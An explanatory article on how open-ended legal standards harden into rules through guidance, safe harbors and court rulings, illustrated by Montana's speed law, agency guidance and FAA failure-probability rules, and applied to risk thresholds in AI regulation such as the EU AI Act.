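# How open-ended legal duties harden into rules, and what this means for risk-based AI obligations

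## What is the difference between a rule and a standard, and what does hardening mean?

Rules and standards are the two main forms that a legal duty can take. Lawmakers fix the content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 75 miles per hour, before anyone acts. They leave most of the content of a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, for officials, judges or juries to settle afterwards, case by case. (Technical standards, the specifications that bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization publish, are a different thing.) Hardening is the process by which people come to apply a standard as a set of rules. Sometimes a legislature rewrites the law, but often the text stays the same and only the behavior of firms and officials changes.

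The distinction matters for AI because some of the main AI laws state their central duty as a standard. The EU AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", and defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. The Act sets no figure for how much risk is too much, so somebody has to decide.

Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, describes a rule as a fixed legal result that follows from one or more "triggering facts". A driver who does 70 where the limit is 65 has broken the law, whether or not the speed was dangerous. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2015), in *How to Do Things with Standards*, focuses on the words a norm contains. The US Constitution bars anyone under thirty-five from the presidency, and a birth certificate shows whether a candidate is old enough. It also forbids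 "excessive" bail and "cruel and unusual" punishments, and applying those words requires judgment. The people who write a rule make all the value judgments themselves, whereas a standard leaves some of them to the police and the courts. Both have drawbacks. The age limit is arbitrary, because nothing of moral importance happens on a thirty-fifth birthday. But people disagree about what is excessive, so someone subject to a standard may be unable to tell whose opinion will decide the case.

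Waldron does not think the line between rules and standards is sharp, and they are better pictured on a scale. A bare duty to drive reasonably is at one end. A duty to drive reasonably given the traffic, the weather and the state of the brakes is a little further along, and a posted speed limit is at the other end. Writing on AI policy often uses other names for the same contrast. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) uses the terms "principle-based" and "rule-based" regulation, and separates how specific a requirement should be from who should specify it.

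### Montana's speed law

Montana has used both a rule and a standard to govern speed on the same roads. From 1955 its traffic code contained a "basic rule", which despite the name was a standard. The version in the Montana Code Annotated, *Speed restrictions* (1997), required people to drive in a careful and prudent manner, at a speed "no greater than is reasonable and proper under the conditions". It listed factors for drivers to weigh, including traffic, brakes, road width and the view ahead. People commonly shortened this standard to "reasonable and prudent". Congress repealed the federal speed limits in late 1995, and from then on the basic rule alone governed daytime speed in most of the state.

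On a Sunday morning in March 1996, a highway patrol officer followed Rudy Stanko's nearly new Camaro for about eight miles at a steady 85 miles per hour, then gave him a ticket. The road was dry and almost empty, but it was narrow and hilly and had no shoulders. Two successive juries convicted him.

On December 23, 1998, the Montana Supreme Court reversed the conviction by four votes to three in *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko*. The officer had offered no opinion on what a reasonable speed would have been. During argument, the court asked the state's attorney general, Joe Mazurek, at what speed a driver in a sound car, on a clear day and a dry road with light traffic, could be sure of obeying the law. He replied that it depended, and confirmed that the 190 or so officers on the road had no guidelines on the exact speed at which a violation began. The majority held the speed clause void for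 vagueness. The clause gave drivers no fair notice of what would get them punished, and it left individual police officers, judges and juries to decide how fast was too fast, which was a question of public policy. The statute listed its factors without indicating how to weigh them, and the majority thought that working out a safe speed from sight lines and stopping distances was a job for highway engineers.

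Chief Justice Turnage dissented, reasoning that drivers had apparently understood the provision for 43 years (though federal limits had applied for part of that time). Justice Regnier, joined by Justice Gray, thought 85 on that stretch of road was plainly unreasonable, whatever doubts the wording might raise elsewhere. The ruling concerned only criminal punishment for speed alone and did not reject standards in general. The majority noted that the state could still prosecute careless and reckless driving, which are also open-ended offenses.

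Montana soon adopted a numerical limit. The Deseret News reported in *Montana's speed law too vague, court says* (1998) that Mazurek would ask legislators for a limit of 75 miles per hour on the interstates, and that people had expected a new speed law even before the court ruled. Road deaths had already built support for one, with 265 people killed in 1997, the worst year since the early 1980s. The new limits took effect on May 28, 1999, according to *Sky no longer the limit on Montanabahn*, an Associated Press report in the same paper. They were 75 on interstates at all hours, and 70 by day and 65 by night on most two-lane roads.

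The old standard remained, however. Under the Montana Code Annotated, *Speed restrictions* (1999), drivers still had to slow to a "reasonable and prudent" speed when conditions called for it, and a speed within the limit was lawful unless a special hazard required a lower one. By the 2023 edition, the interstate limit outside the larger urban areas had risen to 80 miles per hour, and the duty of prudence still applied. Many regulated fields likewise set a number for ordinary cases and keep an open-ended duty alongside it.

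### Guidance, safe harbors and codes of practice

People other than legislators can also make an open-ended duty more specific. Much of the added detail comes from three kinds of instrument, which differ in legal effect.

Guidance is a document in which an authority explains how it interprets a duty or will enforce it, without formally adding to the law. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), states in a standard notice that employers need not follow its guidance unless the text specifically states otherwise, but that those who do "will normally be doing enough to comply with the law". Following the guidance is therefore almost certainly legally safe, but HSE makes no promise about the alternatives.

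A safe harbor is a provision that protects people from liability or penalty, wholly or partly, if they do certain specified things. For example, Texas Law's *Safe Harbors Aren’t Safe For All* (2025) explains that an employer who checks a new worker against E-Verify, an American federal database, faces no penalty if the worker later turns out to have been ineligible. An employer who doesn't use the database has not broken the law by skipping it, and a worker may be able to prove eligibility another way, such as with a green card. In *The Truth About Safe Harbors* (2025), the legal scholar Susan Morse regards such provisions as invaluable tools for developing law step by step. She also warns that others can treat people outside a safe harbor as lawbreakers, although the safe harbor makes nothing they do illegal.

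A code of practice sets out one accepted way of meeting a legal duty, and authorities usually draft it with industry. Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* shows how a code can acquire official standing. Under section 16, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) may approve a code to give "practical guidance" on the Act's general duties. HSE may write the code itself or approve someone else's, but it must first consult other bodies and obtain a minister's consent. An approved code is still not a statute, and under the 2005 text of section 17, *Use of approved codes of practice in criminal proceedings*, a person who fails to observe one is not liable for that failure in itself.

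All three leave the duty formally open, then, and none forbids a firm to meet it differently.

### Formal and practical hardening

In formal hardening, the legal text changes, as when Montana's legislature added a numerical speed limit to the state code in 1999. Anyone can look up the date of such a change. In practical hardening, the text stays the same, but officials enforce, and firms obey, something more definite than the text requires. If Montana's highway patrol had instead told its officers to ticket every driver above 85 and nobody below, the state would have had a speed limit of 85 in practice, with no change to the statute.

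Something similar happened in Texas schools. In 2004 the state's education agency told school districts that their special education policy would not raise an audit flag if no more than 8.5% of their students were in special education. The notice did not forbid a higher share. Over the next decade the statewide share fell from 11.7% to 8.6%, as Texas Law recounts, and the agency withdrew the policy only in 2017, after a federal reprimand. Morse's explanation for why the share ended almost exactly at 8.5% is that administrators wanted to avoid audits, though two statewide percentages cannot prove that the flag caused the whole fall. She also expects that if the government promises not to question spending of up to $10 on an official's food and drink, lobbyists will tend to spend $10.

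Courts can also harden a standard through a series of decisions that each make it more specific. Waldron asks whether judges should treat a standard as an unfinished rule and finish it, or respect the lawmakers' choice to leave it open. Either way, standards seem to have a strong tendency to become more definite, and the legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Frederick Schauer have offered general reasons for this, involving costs and decision-making habits. Practical hardening is harder to notice because no legislature votes on it. It is also easier to reverse, at least in principle, because an authority that never changed the law can withdraw its guidance and return to the original duty.

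### Three ways to write a trigger for AI safeguards

A law on AI safety has to identify the models that call for extra precautions. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three measures that a lawmaker or a company could use: training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model), capability (what the model can do, as measured by tests) and risk itself (the likelihood and severity of harm).

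| Trigger | Sample clause | What someone has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | "The provider of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations must evaluate the model and mitigate systemic risks." | How much calculation the training used |
| Capability | "A developer must apply the listed safeguards before releasing any model that, in tests, enables a novice to plan the production of a biological weapon." | How the model performs in the tests |
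| Risk | "No developer may release a model that adds more than Y percentage points to the probability that cybercriminals will do X dollars' worth of damage with its help." | How likely the harm is with the model and without it |

The compute clause condenses what the EU AI Act provides. The capability clause is invented to fit Koessler and colleagues' definition, and the risk clause adapts one of their examples.

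Compute is the easiest of the three to measure, and a developer can forecast it before training begins. It is also the least closely related to what people care about, since two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in what they can do and how people use them. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use it only to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Choosing between capability and risk is harder.

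People who prefer risk triggers point out that a capability does no harm by itself. The harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how able they are, whether they can get access to it, and how well prepared society is. A risk trigger can take all of this into account, along with the developer's safeguards. Safeguards then help determine whether a model crosses the line at all, whereas a capability trigger requires them once the model has crossed it. A developer with excellent safeguards might therefore satisfy a risk-based duty with a model that would put a careless developer in breach. Koessler and colleagues add that risk can be measured in common units, such as expected deaths, so a regulator could apply the same level of caution to cyberattacks and biological weapons. Capability thresholds that ignore likelihood may also be needlessly strict.

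The main argument for capability triggers is that capabilities are easier to measure than risk. A developer can test a model's capabilities today, and someone else can repeat the test. Estimating the probability of an AI-assisted catastrophe is harder because there are few past incidents to learn from, researchers understand poorly why models fail, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about the attackers. Uncertain estimates are also easy to manipulate, and a company that may release a model only if its estimate falls below a set figure has a strong incentive to produce a low one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that capability thresholds are the most common approach in AI developers' safety frameworks. It also calls for risk thresholds specific enough that different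 evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on a model. Test scores meet that requirement far more easily than probability estimates do.

In June 2024, Koessler and colleagues recommended combining risk thresholds with capability thresholds. They advised companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which capabilities would push risk above that level, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. They expected risk thresholds to play a more direct part if risk estimates improved. More than two years later, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) still describes the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as built on capability thresholds.

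Here is an example, with invented figures, of what can happen in the middle step. Suppose a law allows a model to add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack. Analysts put the chance that a serious group tries to use the model in a given year at 2%, and they believe the developer's safeguards stop nine attempts in ten. The added risk is then 0.02 × 0.1 × *u*, where *u* is how much the model raises the group's chance of success once the safeguards have failed. The model complies if *u* is at most 0.5, or 50 percentage points. Without safeguards, the limit on *u* would be 5 percentage points. The duty depends on risk as long as people actually estimate all three numbers for each model.

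Suppose that nobody can estimate the first two numbers with any confidence, so everyone adopts the same conventional values for every model. Only *u* still varies, and developers measure *u* by testing what the model can do. The law is still worded in terms of probability, but any two models with the same capabilities now get the same result, however different their safeguards or users. A risk-based duty that works this way is a de facto capability rule. Koessler and colleagues point out a similar mismatch in OpenAI's 2023 framework, which used the name "risk thresholds" for limits that it defined by capabilities.

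Developers began with capability thresholds. Lawmakers who write a duty in terms of risk are asking for something broader. The central question is whether a duty framed in terms of the probability of catastrophe will harden in practice into a rule about what a model can do, like the thresholds developers started with.

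## Why do open-ended duties turn into checklists?

Open-ended duties turn into checklists partly because working out what they require takes time and money. When similar cases keep coming up, working out the answer once and writing it down saves both. Kaplow's *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) restates an economic model of this choice that he first published in 1992. Standards also harden when nobody has compared the costs, because judges look for tests to apply, firms fear penalties, and regulators publish advice that few people dare to ignore.

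### The cost of deciding the same thing again

Kaplow's example is a law against releasing hazardous substances, which can either list the substances (a rule) or leave a court to decide afterwards whether one was hazardous (a standard). The list costs more to write, because somebody has to study the substances and choose safe limits, but it is cheaper to use, since firms and courts can consult it instead of paying for their own studies. Firms are also more likely to do what lawmakers want if they can find out cheaply what that is. Kaplow concludes that rules suit common activities, such as the disposal of dry-cleaning fluid by many small shops, while standards suit activities so varied that any particular situation is rare.

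Suppose a rule costs 4 million to write and a standard costs 0.5 million, and each decision costs 0.06 million under the rule and 0.2 million under the standard. The rule costs 3.5 million more at the start but saves 0.14 million per decision, so the two break even at 25 decisions. If ten decisions arise, the standard is cheaper, at a total of 2.5 million against 4.6 million. If 100 arise, the rule is cheaper, at 10 million against 20.5 million.

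The need for a rule depends partly on how often firms must decide for themselves what the law requires. Kaplow warns against judging that need by the number of court cases, because thousands of people may have to make such decisions even if hardly anyone sues.

Under the model, a standard makes more sense than a rule when a field has few providers and very different products. Suppose five developers each release two major AI models a year, and each release requires one decision. At ten decisions a year, the rule in the example takes two and a half years to recover its cost. If the rule fits only half of the AI models, and the others still need a full inquiry at 0.2 million each, the average saving per decision falls to 0.07 million and the break-even point rises to 50 decisions, or five years. The technology may well have changed by then, and somebody would have to pay to rewrite the rule.

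Even with few firms, a regulator may have to make many decisions, because it may have to judge each model separately for several kinds of harm, and again after each major update. Writing a rule also costs less if someone else has already drafted one. If adapting the firms' own safety policies makes the rule only 0.7 million more expensive to write than the standard, the break-even point drops to five decisions.

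Kaplow's model shows which form of law would be cheaper for society as a whole, but it doesn't predict what officials will do. He notes that regulators may care more about their own costs than about firms' costs. A regulator might leave the duty vague for years if it would have to pay for the drafting while firms got most of the savings.

Kaplow's account helps explain how standards harden in practice. He focuses on how much of the law's content people can know in advance, whatever its wording. If everyone expects courts to rely on a recent government study of dangerous substances, he regards the standard as almost the same as a rule that incorporates the study. He also questions why legal systems so often wait for court rulings to make a standard more specific. The main benefit of waiting is better information, but a single case provides only one data point, and a commissioned study would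 often reveal more.

### Decision-makers who write their own rules

In *The Tyranny of Choice and the Rulification of Standards* (2005), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer pointed out that judges and officials often make rules when lawmakers have given them a standard, a habit he called "rulification". As Coenen quotes him in *Rules Against Rulification* (2014), people who interpret standards import rules from elsewhere, impose rules on their own decisions, and fill gaps with "three- and four-part tests". Schauer suggested that officials often don't want as much discretion as they can get, because people can find a wide choice burdensome and will narrow it for themselves.

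Peat (2019), in *The Tyranny of Choice and the Interpretation of Standards*, applies the same idea to the European Court of Human Rights, which uses consensus among European states to interpret terms such as "necessity". The psychological evidence for it is weaker than either title implies. In 2010 Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined the results of 50 experiments on choice overload and found an average effect close to zero, though results varied widely. Rulification may therefore result more from ordinary pressures on officials, such as the need to justify decisions and treat people alike, than from a dislike of choice.

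Standards can also harden without any such preference. Coenen, building on work by the legal scholar Mark Rosen, imagines a theme park where a sign says that people must be "mature enough to ride". A newborn obviously isn't and a calm adult is, so disputes are about people in between. Suppose one decision turns away a twelve-year-old and another admits an otherwise similar thirteen-year-old. If those decisions bind whoever decides next, being a teenager now counts in a rider's favor. A later ruling might exclude anyone who cuts in line. After enough rulings, a careful reader could list the conditions for riding, although nobody had amended the sign.

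Coenen argues that lower courts can turn a vague standard into a specific rule more easily than they can do the reverse. A court that makes a standard more specific fills a gap the higher court left, while a court that loosens a rule contradicts it and has to explain why. A ride operator would have to give a similar explanation for admitting someone just under the limit when the sign says "at least five feet tall".

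Even so, rules do loosen. In *The Convergence of Rules and Standards* (2003), Schauer argued that rules and standards tend to grow more alike as people use them, because standards acquire subsidiary rules and rules acquire exceptions. He later explained why judges in particular might add too many exceptions, in an argument that Sherwin summarizes in *Judges as Rulemakers*. A rule that gives the right answer 99 times in 100 may be excellent, but the people who think it has treated them unfairly are the most likely to sue, so judges see an unusually large share of the bad cases. Faced with one vivid example, they may conclude that the rule itself is faulty.

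Sherwin thinks this account is too pessimistic about judges. She argues that looking for analogies in earlier decisions exposes judges to many situations besides the one in dispute, which gives them some protection against being misled by it. She offers no data to support this.

Covey (2016), in *Rules, Standards, Sentencing, and the Nature of Law*, also argues that rules and standards tend to converge in practice. The ways he considers include precedent, exceptions, interpretation and enforcers' discretion. For example, a traffic officer who ignores drivers slightly over the speed limit softens the rule without changing its wording. If Schauer and Covey are right, a hardened duty will usually end up as fairly definite requirements with some room for exceptions, much like Montana's speed law after 1999.

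### Uncertain liability and the pull of a safe harbor

Firms have their own reasons to want definite rules. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, Calfee and Craswell (1985) modeled a firm that must act before it knows exactly what a court will require. They assumed that the firm cares only about its average profit, not about risk. In one of their examples, a railroad's trains throw sparks that may set neighboring fields on fire, and the railroad can reduce the danger by running fewer trains or spending more on spark arresters.

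Let *x* be the level of danger that the railroad chooses, *B*(*x*) its benefit from operating at that level, and *L*(*x*) the expected damage to its neighbors. *F*(*x*) is the probability that a court will find the level too high. If a railroad that loses in court pays for all the damage, its expected profit is:

*B*(*x*) − *F*(*x*)*L*(*x*)

The best level for society, *x\**, is the one at which a little more danger would bring the railroad exactly as much benefit as it would cost the neighbors. Calfee and Craswell asked whether the railroad would choose that level. At *x\**, the effect of a small increase in danger on its expected profit is:

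[1 − *F*(*x\**)]*L*′(*x\**) − *F*′(*x\**)*L*(*x\**)

The primes mark rates of change. The expression before the minus sign is the part of the extra damage that the railroad expects not to pay for, which tempts it to be too careless. The expression after it reflects the higher chance of having to pay for all the damage, which pushes the railroad to be too careful. Either can be larger. The railroad is more likely to be too careful when a small improvement greatly reduces its chance of losing in court, and when even a slight violation is very expensive.

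Firms' incentives therefore depend heavily on the penalty for narrowly missing the legal standard. If courts charged firms only for the damage beyond what the law allowed, a firm that narrowly missed would pay almost nothing. Calfee and Craswell show that firms would then have no incentive to take excessive care, only an incentive to take too little. A large fixed penalty encourages excessive care, because a firm that narrowly misses the standard pays as much as one that made no effort.

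Uncertainty alone does not make firms behave alike, since each can weigh the cost of care against the risk of a penalty differently. They converge when somebody offers them a way to avoid that risk, such as the safe harbors in some American AI laws. The following invented example shows how a safe harbor can affect a firm that faces a penalty of 100 million.

| The firm's choice | Cost of care | Chance of penalty | Expected penalty | Total expected cost |
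|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low care | 10m | 20% | 20m | 30m |
| Medium care | 18m | 5% | 5m | 23m |
| High care | 25m | 1% | 1m | 26m |

Without a safe harbor, the firm spends 18 million. Raising its spending from 10 to 18 million costs 8 million and reduces the expected penalty by 15 million. Raising it further to 25 million would cost another 7 million but reduce the expected penalty by only 4 million.

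Now suppose the legislature adds a safe harbor that eliminates the risk of a penalty. The firm will adopt it if meeting its requirements costs less than 23 million. If they cost 12 million, the firm cuts its spending on care by a third, from 18 million to 12 million. If they cost 22 million, its spending rises to that amount. But if a 2% chance of the penalty remained, the firm would ignore the 22 million safe harbor, because the expected total would then be 24 million.

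A safe harbor can therefore raise or lower the level of care, and either way it leads firms to follow the same list of steps. A firm that would otherwise have spent 25 million has as much reason to accept the 12 million version as one that would have spent 18 million. The amounts also don't measure how well the money is spent. A firm might prevent more harm by spending 18 million on precautions suited to its product than by spending 22 million on the listed ones, but the listed ones protect it from the penalty.

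Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, explain why firms may accept stricter rules in return for clear ones, even if they are not risk-averse. Their example is a livestock farm that wants to avoid being classified as a "significant contributor" of pollutants. Suppose the farm captures 60% of its waste. If the regulator might require anything from 50% to 70%, the farm can fall short by at most 10 points. If the regulator might require anything from 30% to 90%, it can fall short by 30. With the wider range, the farm might also exceed the requirement by 30 points instead of 10, but nobody rewards it for that. Regulators often concentrate on the worst violations or punish them more heavily, so greater legal uncertainty makes the farm worse off on average.

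Uncertainty about whether the regulator will detect a violation, or how large the penalty will be, does not have this effect in the model. Firms therefore have particular reason to lobby for clarity about what the law requires.

The person who decides to use a safe harbor often suffers little of the harm it causes. Morse finds that safe harbors are especially likely to harm outsiders when intermediaries put them into practice. An employer that uses E-Verify, for instance, must satisfy several groups, dislikes uncertainty and finds close monitoring expensive, so it may rely on the database alone.

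### Guidance that binds in practice

Firms that follow a safe harbor get a legal benefit. Guidance often has a similar effect without promising them anything. Kaplow says that public statements by enforcement agencies guide later behavior, although they have less authority than court rulings.

An American appeals court described how this can happen in *Appalachian Power Co. v. EPA* (2000). The Clean Air Act requires large sources of pollution to have operating permits, which states usually issue. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had adopted a short regulation on the monitoring that permits must include. In 1998 it issued a long guidance document in which it told state officials, in much more detail, when existing monitoring was inadequate and what to do about it. Power companies and other industry groups challenged the document. The EPA replied that the document was only guidance,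 and pointed to a closing paragraph that disclaimed any binding effect.

Despite the disclaimer, the court considered how the agency behaved. It would treat a document as binding in practice if headquarters acted as though the document controlled decisions in the field, if the agency based enforcement on it, or if the agency led companies or state officials to believe that permits would be invalid unless they followed it. By those tests, the EPA had given the states their "marching orders". The court set aside the whole document because the agency had not followed the procedure for making a regulation, which includes publishing a draft and considering public comments.

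The opinion also described a familiar sequence in which Congress passes a broadly worded statute, the agency writes a regulation that is also broad, and the agency then adds guidance over the years until a few words have grown into hundreds of pages. Agencies have a reason to work this way because guidance is quicker to issue than a regulation. In Kaplow's model, guidance reduces the effort of writing something that works like a rule.

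The *Appalachian Power* test targets agencies that treat their guidance as law, but firms may follow guidance even if the agency is willing to be flexible. Nicholas Parrillo, a legal scholar at Yale, investigated why in *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), which grew out of a study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal advisory body. He interviewed 135 people from agencies, industry and non-governmental organizations, in fields including drugs, banking and the environment.

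Parrillo found that the pressure on firms to follow guidance depended heavily on how they were regulated. It was strong where a firm needed permission to act. A company waiting for approval of a drug loses money with every month of delay, so it has little reason to argue that a suggestion in the guidance is legally optional. Firms that deal with the same officials repeatedly also want to keep their goodwill, because an inspector makes many small decisions and may give a cooperative firm the benefit of the doubt. Where regulators act only after a violation, a firm may still follow the guidance because an investigation would be costly and embarrassing even if the firm eventually won.

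Some of the pressure to follow guidance comes from inside firms. Large companies employ compliance officers, whose job is to keep the firm out of trouble and who may have worked for the regulator. They often take guidance seriously out of professional habit. A manager who wants to depart from it has to persuade them first, and the agency may never learn that anyone considered doing so.

Parrillo found that officials were sometimes inflexible about guidance, but often for mundane reasons, and did not find that agencies were generally using it as a trick to avoid making regulations. To let one firm depart from the guidance in a principled way, officials have to study its argument, explain their decision and be ready to do the same for others in a similar position, which takes staff time. Competitors that have already paid to follow the guidance may also complain about favoritism. It is easier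 to tell everyone to follow the document, particularly as many firms ask for consistency.

His interviews are good evidence of why people in these systems say they act as they do, but they cannot show how often guidance binds in practice or how firms would have behaved without it. They suggest that a disclaimer will have little effect if a firm needs the agency's approval and cannot risk a delay. Courts can stop an agency from insisting on its guidance, but they cannot easily keep a cautious firm from following it.

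A more benign reason to follow guidance is that people may not know how to do the job well without it. *Experimental analysis of the effect of standards on compliance and performance* (2018) reports that specific instructions produced better work than a vague standard when participants needed information and guidance, as they did in an editing task. A small firm with no safety experts may need similar help to meet a duty to keep risk acceptable.

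### Black's paradoxes of principles-based regulation

Some regulators have tried to keep duties broad. In the 2000s Britain's main financial regulator, the Financial Services Authority, promoted "principles-based" regulation. It had a short list of principles, one of which required firms to pay due regard to their customers' interests and treat them fairly. The regulator wanted senior managers to work out how to do this in their own business, instead of telling their lawyers to check a detailed rulebook.

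In *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (2008), the legal scholar Julia Black identified seven paradoxes, meaning ways principles-based regulation can produce the opposite of what its supporters want. Principles can be worded generally and still become precise through interpretation, as the regulator issues guidance and speeches and firms compare notes. Firms with room to experiment may all behave cautiously and alike, because none wants to be the one whose interpretation turns out to be wrong.

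Black explains how a regulator's enforcement can accidentally encourage checklists. If the regulator never punishes anyone for breaking a principle, firms will stop taking the principle seriously. If it often punishes firms for conduct they believed was acceptable, they will demand detailed rules to protect themselves. The regulator has to enforce the principle enough to make it credible, but not so aggressively that firms refuse to act without written instructions. Calfee and Craswell treat the firm's uncertainty as given, whereas in Black's account the regulator partly creates it through the cases it chooses to bring.

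Principles-based regulation is supposed to build trust between regulators and firms, but it works well only if they already trust each other to some extent. A firm has to believe that the regulator will not use hindsight to punish a reasonable mistake, and the regulator has to believe that the firm is trying to meet the purpose of the duty. Without that trust, both may prefer a checklist, which the firm can use as a defense and the regulator can use to show that it did its job.

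The other paradoxes concern communication, ethics and firms' internal management. Broad principles can help a regulator explain its aims, but they can also leave firms unsure what it expects. They can lead managers to think about what is right, or reduce ethics to another risk for the compliance department to manage. They can let a firm design its own controls while overloading the people who have to run them. A firm without the staff to interpret a principle is likely to copy other firms or buy a ready-made answer from a consultant.

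Black's article analyzes how such systems can go wrong but does not measure how often they do. Its paradoxes can also support either outcome, so they are not enough to predict that a particular principle will harden. They are most useful for identifying what to watch, such as how much guidance the regulator publishes and whether it ever accepts an unusual approach. *From Principles to Rules* nevertheless advises AI regulators to begin with principles.

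### When hardening is weak or reverses

Low penalties make a safe harbor less attractive. If the penalty in the earlier example were 10 million instead of 100 million, the firm would spend only 10 million on care and expect to pay another 2 million in penalties, rather than spend 22 million to qualify for the safe harbor. Penalties that rise gradually from zero have a similar effect, because a firm that falls just short of the standard faces only a small penalty. In both cases, the firm may take too little care.

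A higher authority can also forbid a checklist. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), which Coenen discusses, the issue was whether a police dog's reaction to a car gave officers enough reason to search the car for drugs. Florida's highest court had required the state to produce records of the dog's training, certification and field performance, along with evidence of the officer's experience handling it. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected this "strict evidentiary checklist" and told judges to consider all the circumstances with common sense. Coenen calls such an instruction a rule against rulification.

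In the same opinion, however, the Supreme Court allowed a shortcut. It said that a dog's satisfactory performance in a certification or training program could itself be sufficient reason to trust the dog, unless the defendant produced evidence to the contrary. Police departments therefore still knew which document to obtain. Coenen also points out that a ban on rulification stops lower courts from trying out different tests, whose results the Supreme Court could learn from.

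Sometimes the people subject to a duty, or those who enforce it, prefer to keep it vague. Baker and Raskolnikov find that firms benefit from uncertainty if they need advance approval from a cautious regulator, one that approves only proposals that comfortably meet its reading of the law. A firm has a chance of approval if the regulator decides that the law requires very little. If the regulator decides that the law requires a lot, it rejects the proposal, and how far the proposal fell short makes no difference to the firm.

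This is compatible with Parrillo's finding that the need for approval makes firms follow guidance closely. Baker and Raskolnikov consider what kind of law a firm would like to have, while Parrillo describes what it does once the agency has announced what it wants. A firm might well lobby against new guidance and then follow it closely.

Vagueness can help the state as well. *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* (Almendares and Gilbert, 2025) argues that standards can increase compliance by hiding the state's capacity to enforce the law. When somebody openly breaks a clear rule and goes unpunished, others learn that enforcement is weak. Under a vague standard, they may think the regulator judged the conduct acceptable. Kaplow mentions a related concern that precise rules on fraud and tax evasion can show people how to get around the law. A small regulator facing firms with excellent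 lawyers might keep a duty open for both reasons.

Even a duty that has formally hardened can become more open again, as happened with American sentencing. Federal judges once had wide discretion below the statutory maximum, and critics complained that similar offenders received very different punishments. In 1984 Congress created a commission to write detailed sentencing guidelines, which judges generally had to follow. Covey cites research that found the expected difference between two judges' average sentences fell from 17% to 11% in the guidelines' early years. He also cites studies linking the new system to larger racial disparities, and concludes that no clear proof exists that disparity fell overall.

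In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the mandatory federal sentencing guidelines violated the constitutional right to a jury trial, and it made them advisory. Judges may now depart from the guidelines, but they still have to calculate the recommended range before they choose a sentence. In most cases, that range remains the starting point for discussion.

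## What happened to probability-based duties in aviation, nuclear power, workplace safety and banking?

Aviation, nuclear power, workplace safety and banking all have legal duties that depend on how likely something is to go wrong. Their regulators have had decades to work out how to apply these duties. They still calculate probabilities in some areas, but in others they have replaced the calculation with a list of precautions or a simple numerical limit.

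### Aviation: one in a billion

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve the design of every new American airliner. Since 1970 its regulations have limited the probability of dangerous failures in an aircraft's systems. Under the current wording, in the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a "catastrophic" failure, one that would kill more than one person and usually destroy the airplane, must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from any single fault. The regulation defines "extremely improbable" as something that nobody expects to happen during the operational life of all airplanes of that type, without giving a numerical probability.

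The number is in the guidance. The FAA's *System Design Analysis* (1982) was the first in a series of advisory circulars on how to meet this regulation, and the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is the latest. It gives these guidelines, each of which is an order of magnitude, not an exact limit:

| Effect of the failure | Required likelihood in words | Guideline per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
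| Major: significantly smaller safety margins or a much busier crew | Remote | 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion or less |

The figure of one in a billion comes from the British certification of Concorde in the 1960s. According to the FAA, British officials put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. They concluded that system failures on a new airplane should cause fewer than one such accident in 10 million hours. Checking this by adding up every possible hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an airplane had no more than 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the total, or one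 in a billion flight hours. The figure therefore rests on two rough estimates and an assumed round number, but the FAA has kept it because airplanes designed this way have had an acceptable safety record.

Engineers can show that a design meets such a low probability without testing it for a billion hours, because they calculate the probability from the failure rates of parts that fail far more often. Suppose an airplane has three hydraulic systems and can fly on any one of them, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If they fail independently, the chance of losing all three in the same hour is 0.001³, or one in a billion. A manufacturer can measure a rate of 1 in 1,000 from tests and service records. The multiplication is valid only if nothing can disable all three systems at once, so engineers must also look for shared causes, such as a fire, a burst tire or a maintenance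 error.

The FAA does not accept a probability calculation by itself. Data on component failures are seldom precise, so the agency expects manufacturers to make cautious allowances for uncertainty and to use engineering judgment. A design that meets the numerical limit can still be unacceptable if experience suggests that the failure can happen. With narrow exceptions, the FAA also rejects any design in which a single fault would be catastrophic, even if the estimated probability of that fault is low.

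Some of the inputs have become conventions. The 2024 circular includes tables of probabilities that manufacturers may use without further justification, such as a 1 in 100 chance per flight of a tailwind above 10 knots during takeoff or landing. These agreed figures can be far from the measured rates. For flight conditions that require a stall warning, the tables list 1 in 100 flights beside a later estimate of 4 in a million.

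The FAA also exempts airliners' emergency lighting and escape equipment from its probability requirement. The events that lead to an evacuation vary so much that the agency could not define scenarios in which a manufacturer could calculate the risk. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

The circular has no legal force, and manufacturers may propose other methods. But they cannot sell an airliner without the FAA's approval, and Parrillo found guidance hardest to resist when firms need such approval. The FAA also advises manufacturers to agree on their method with the agency early.

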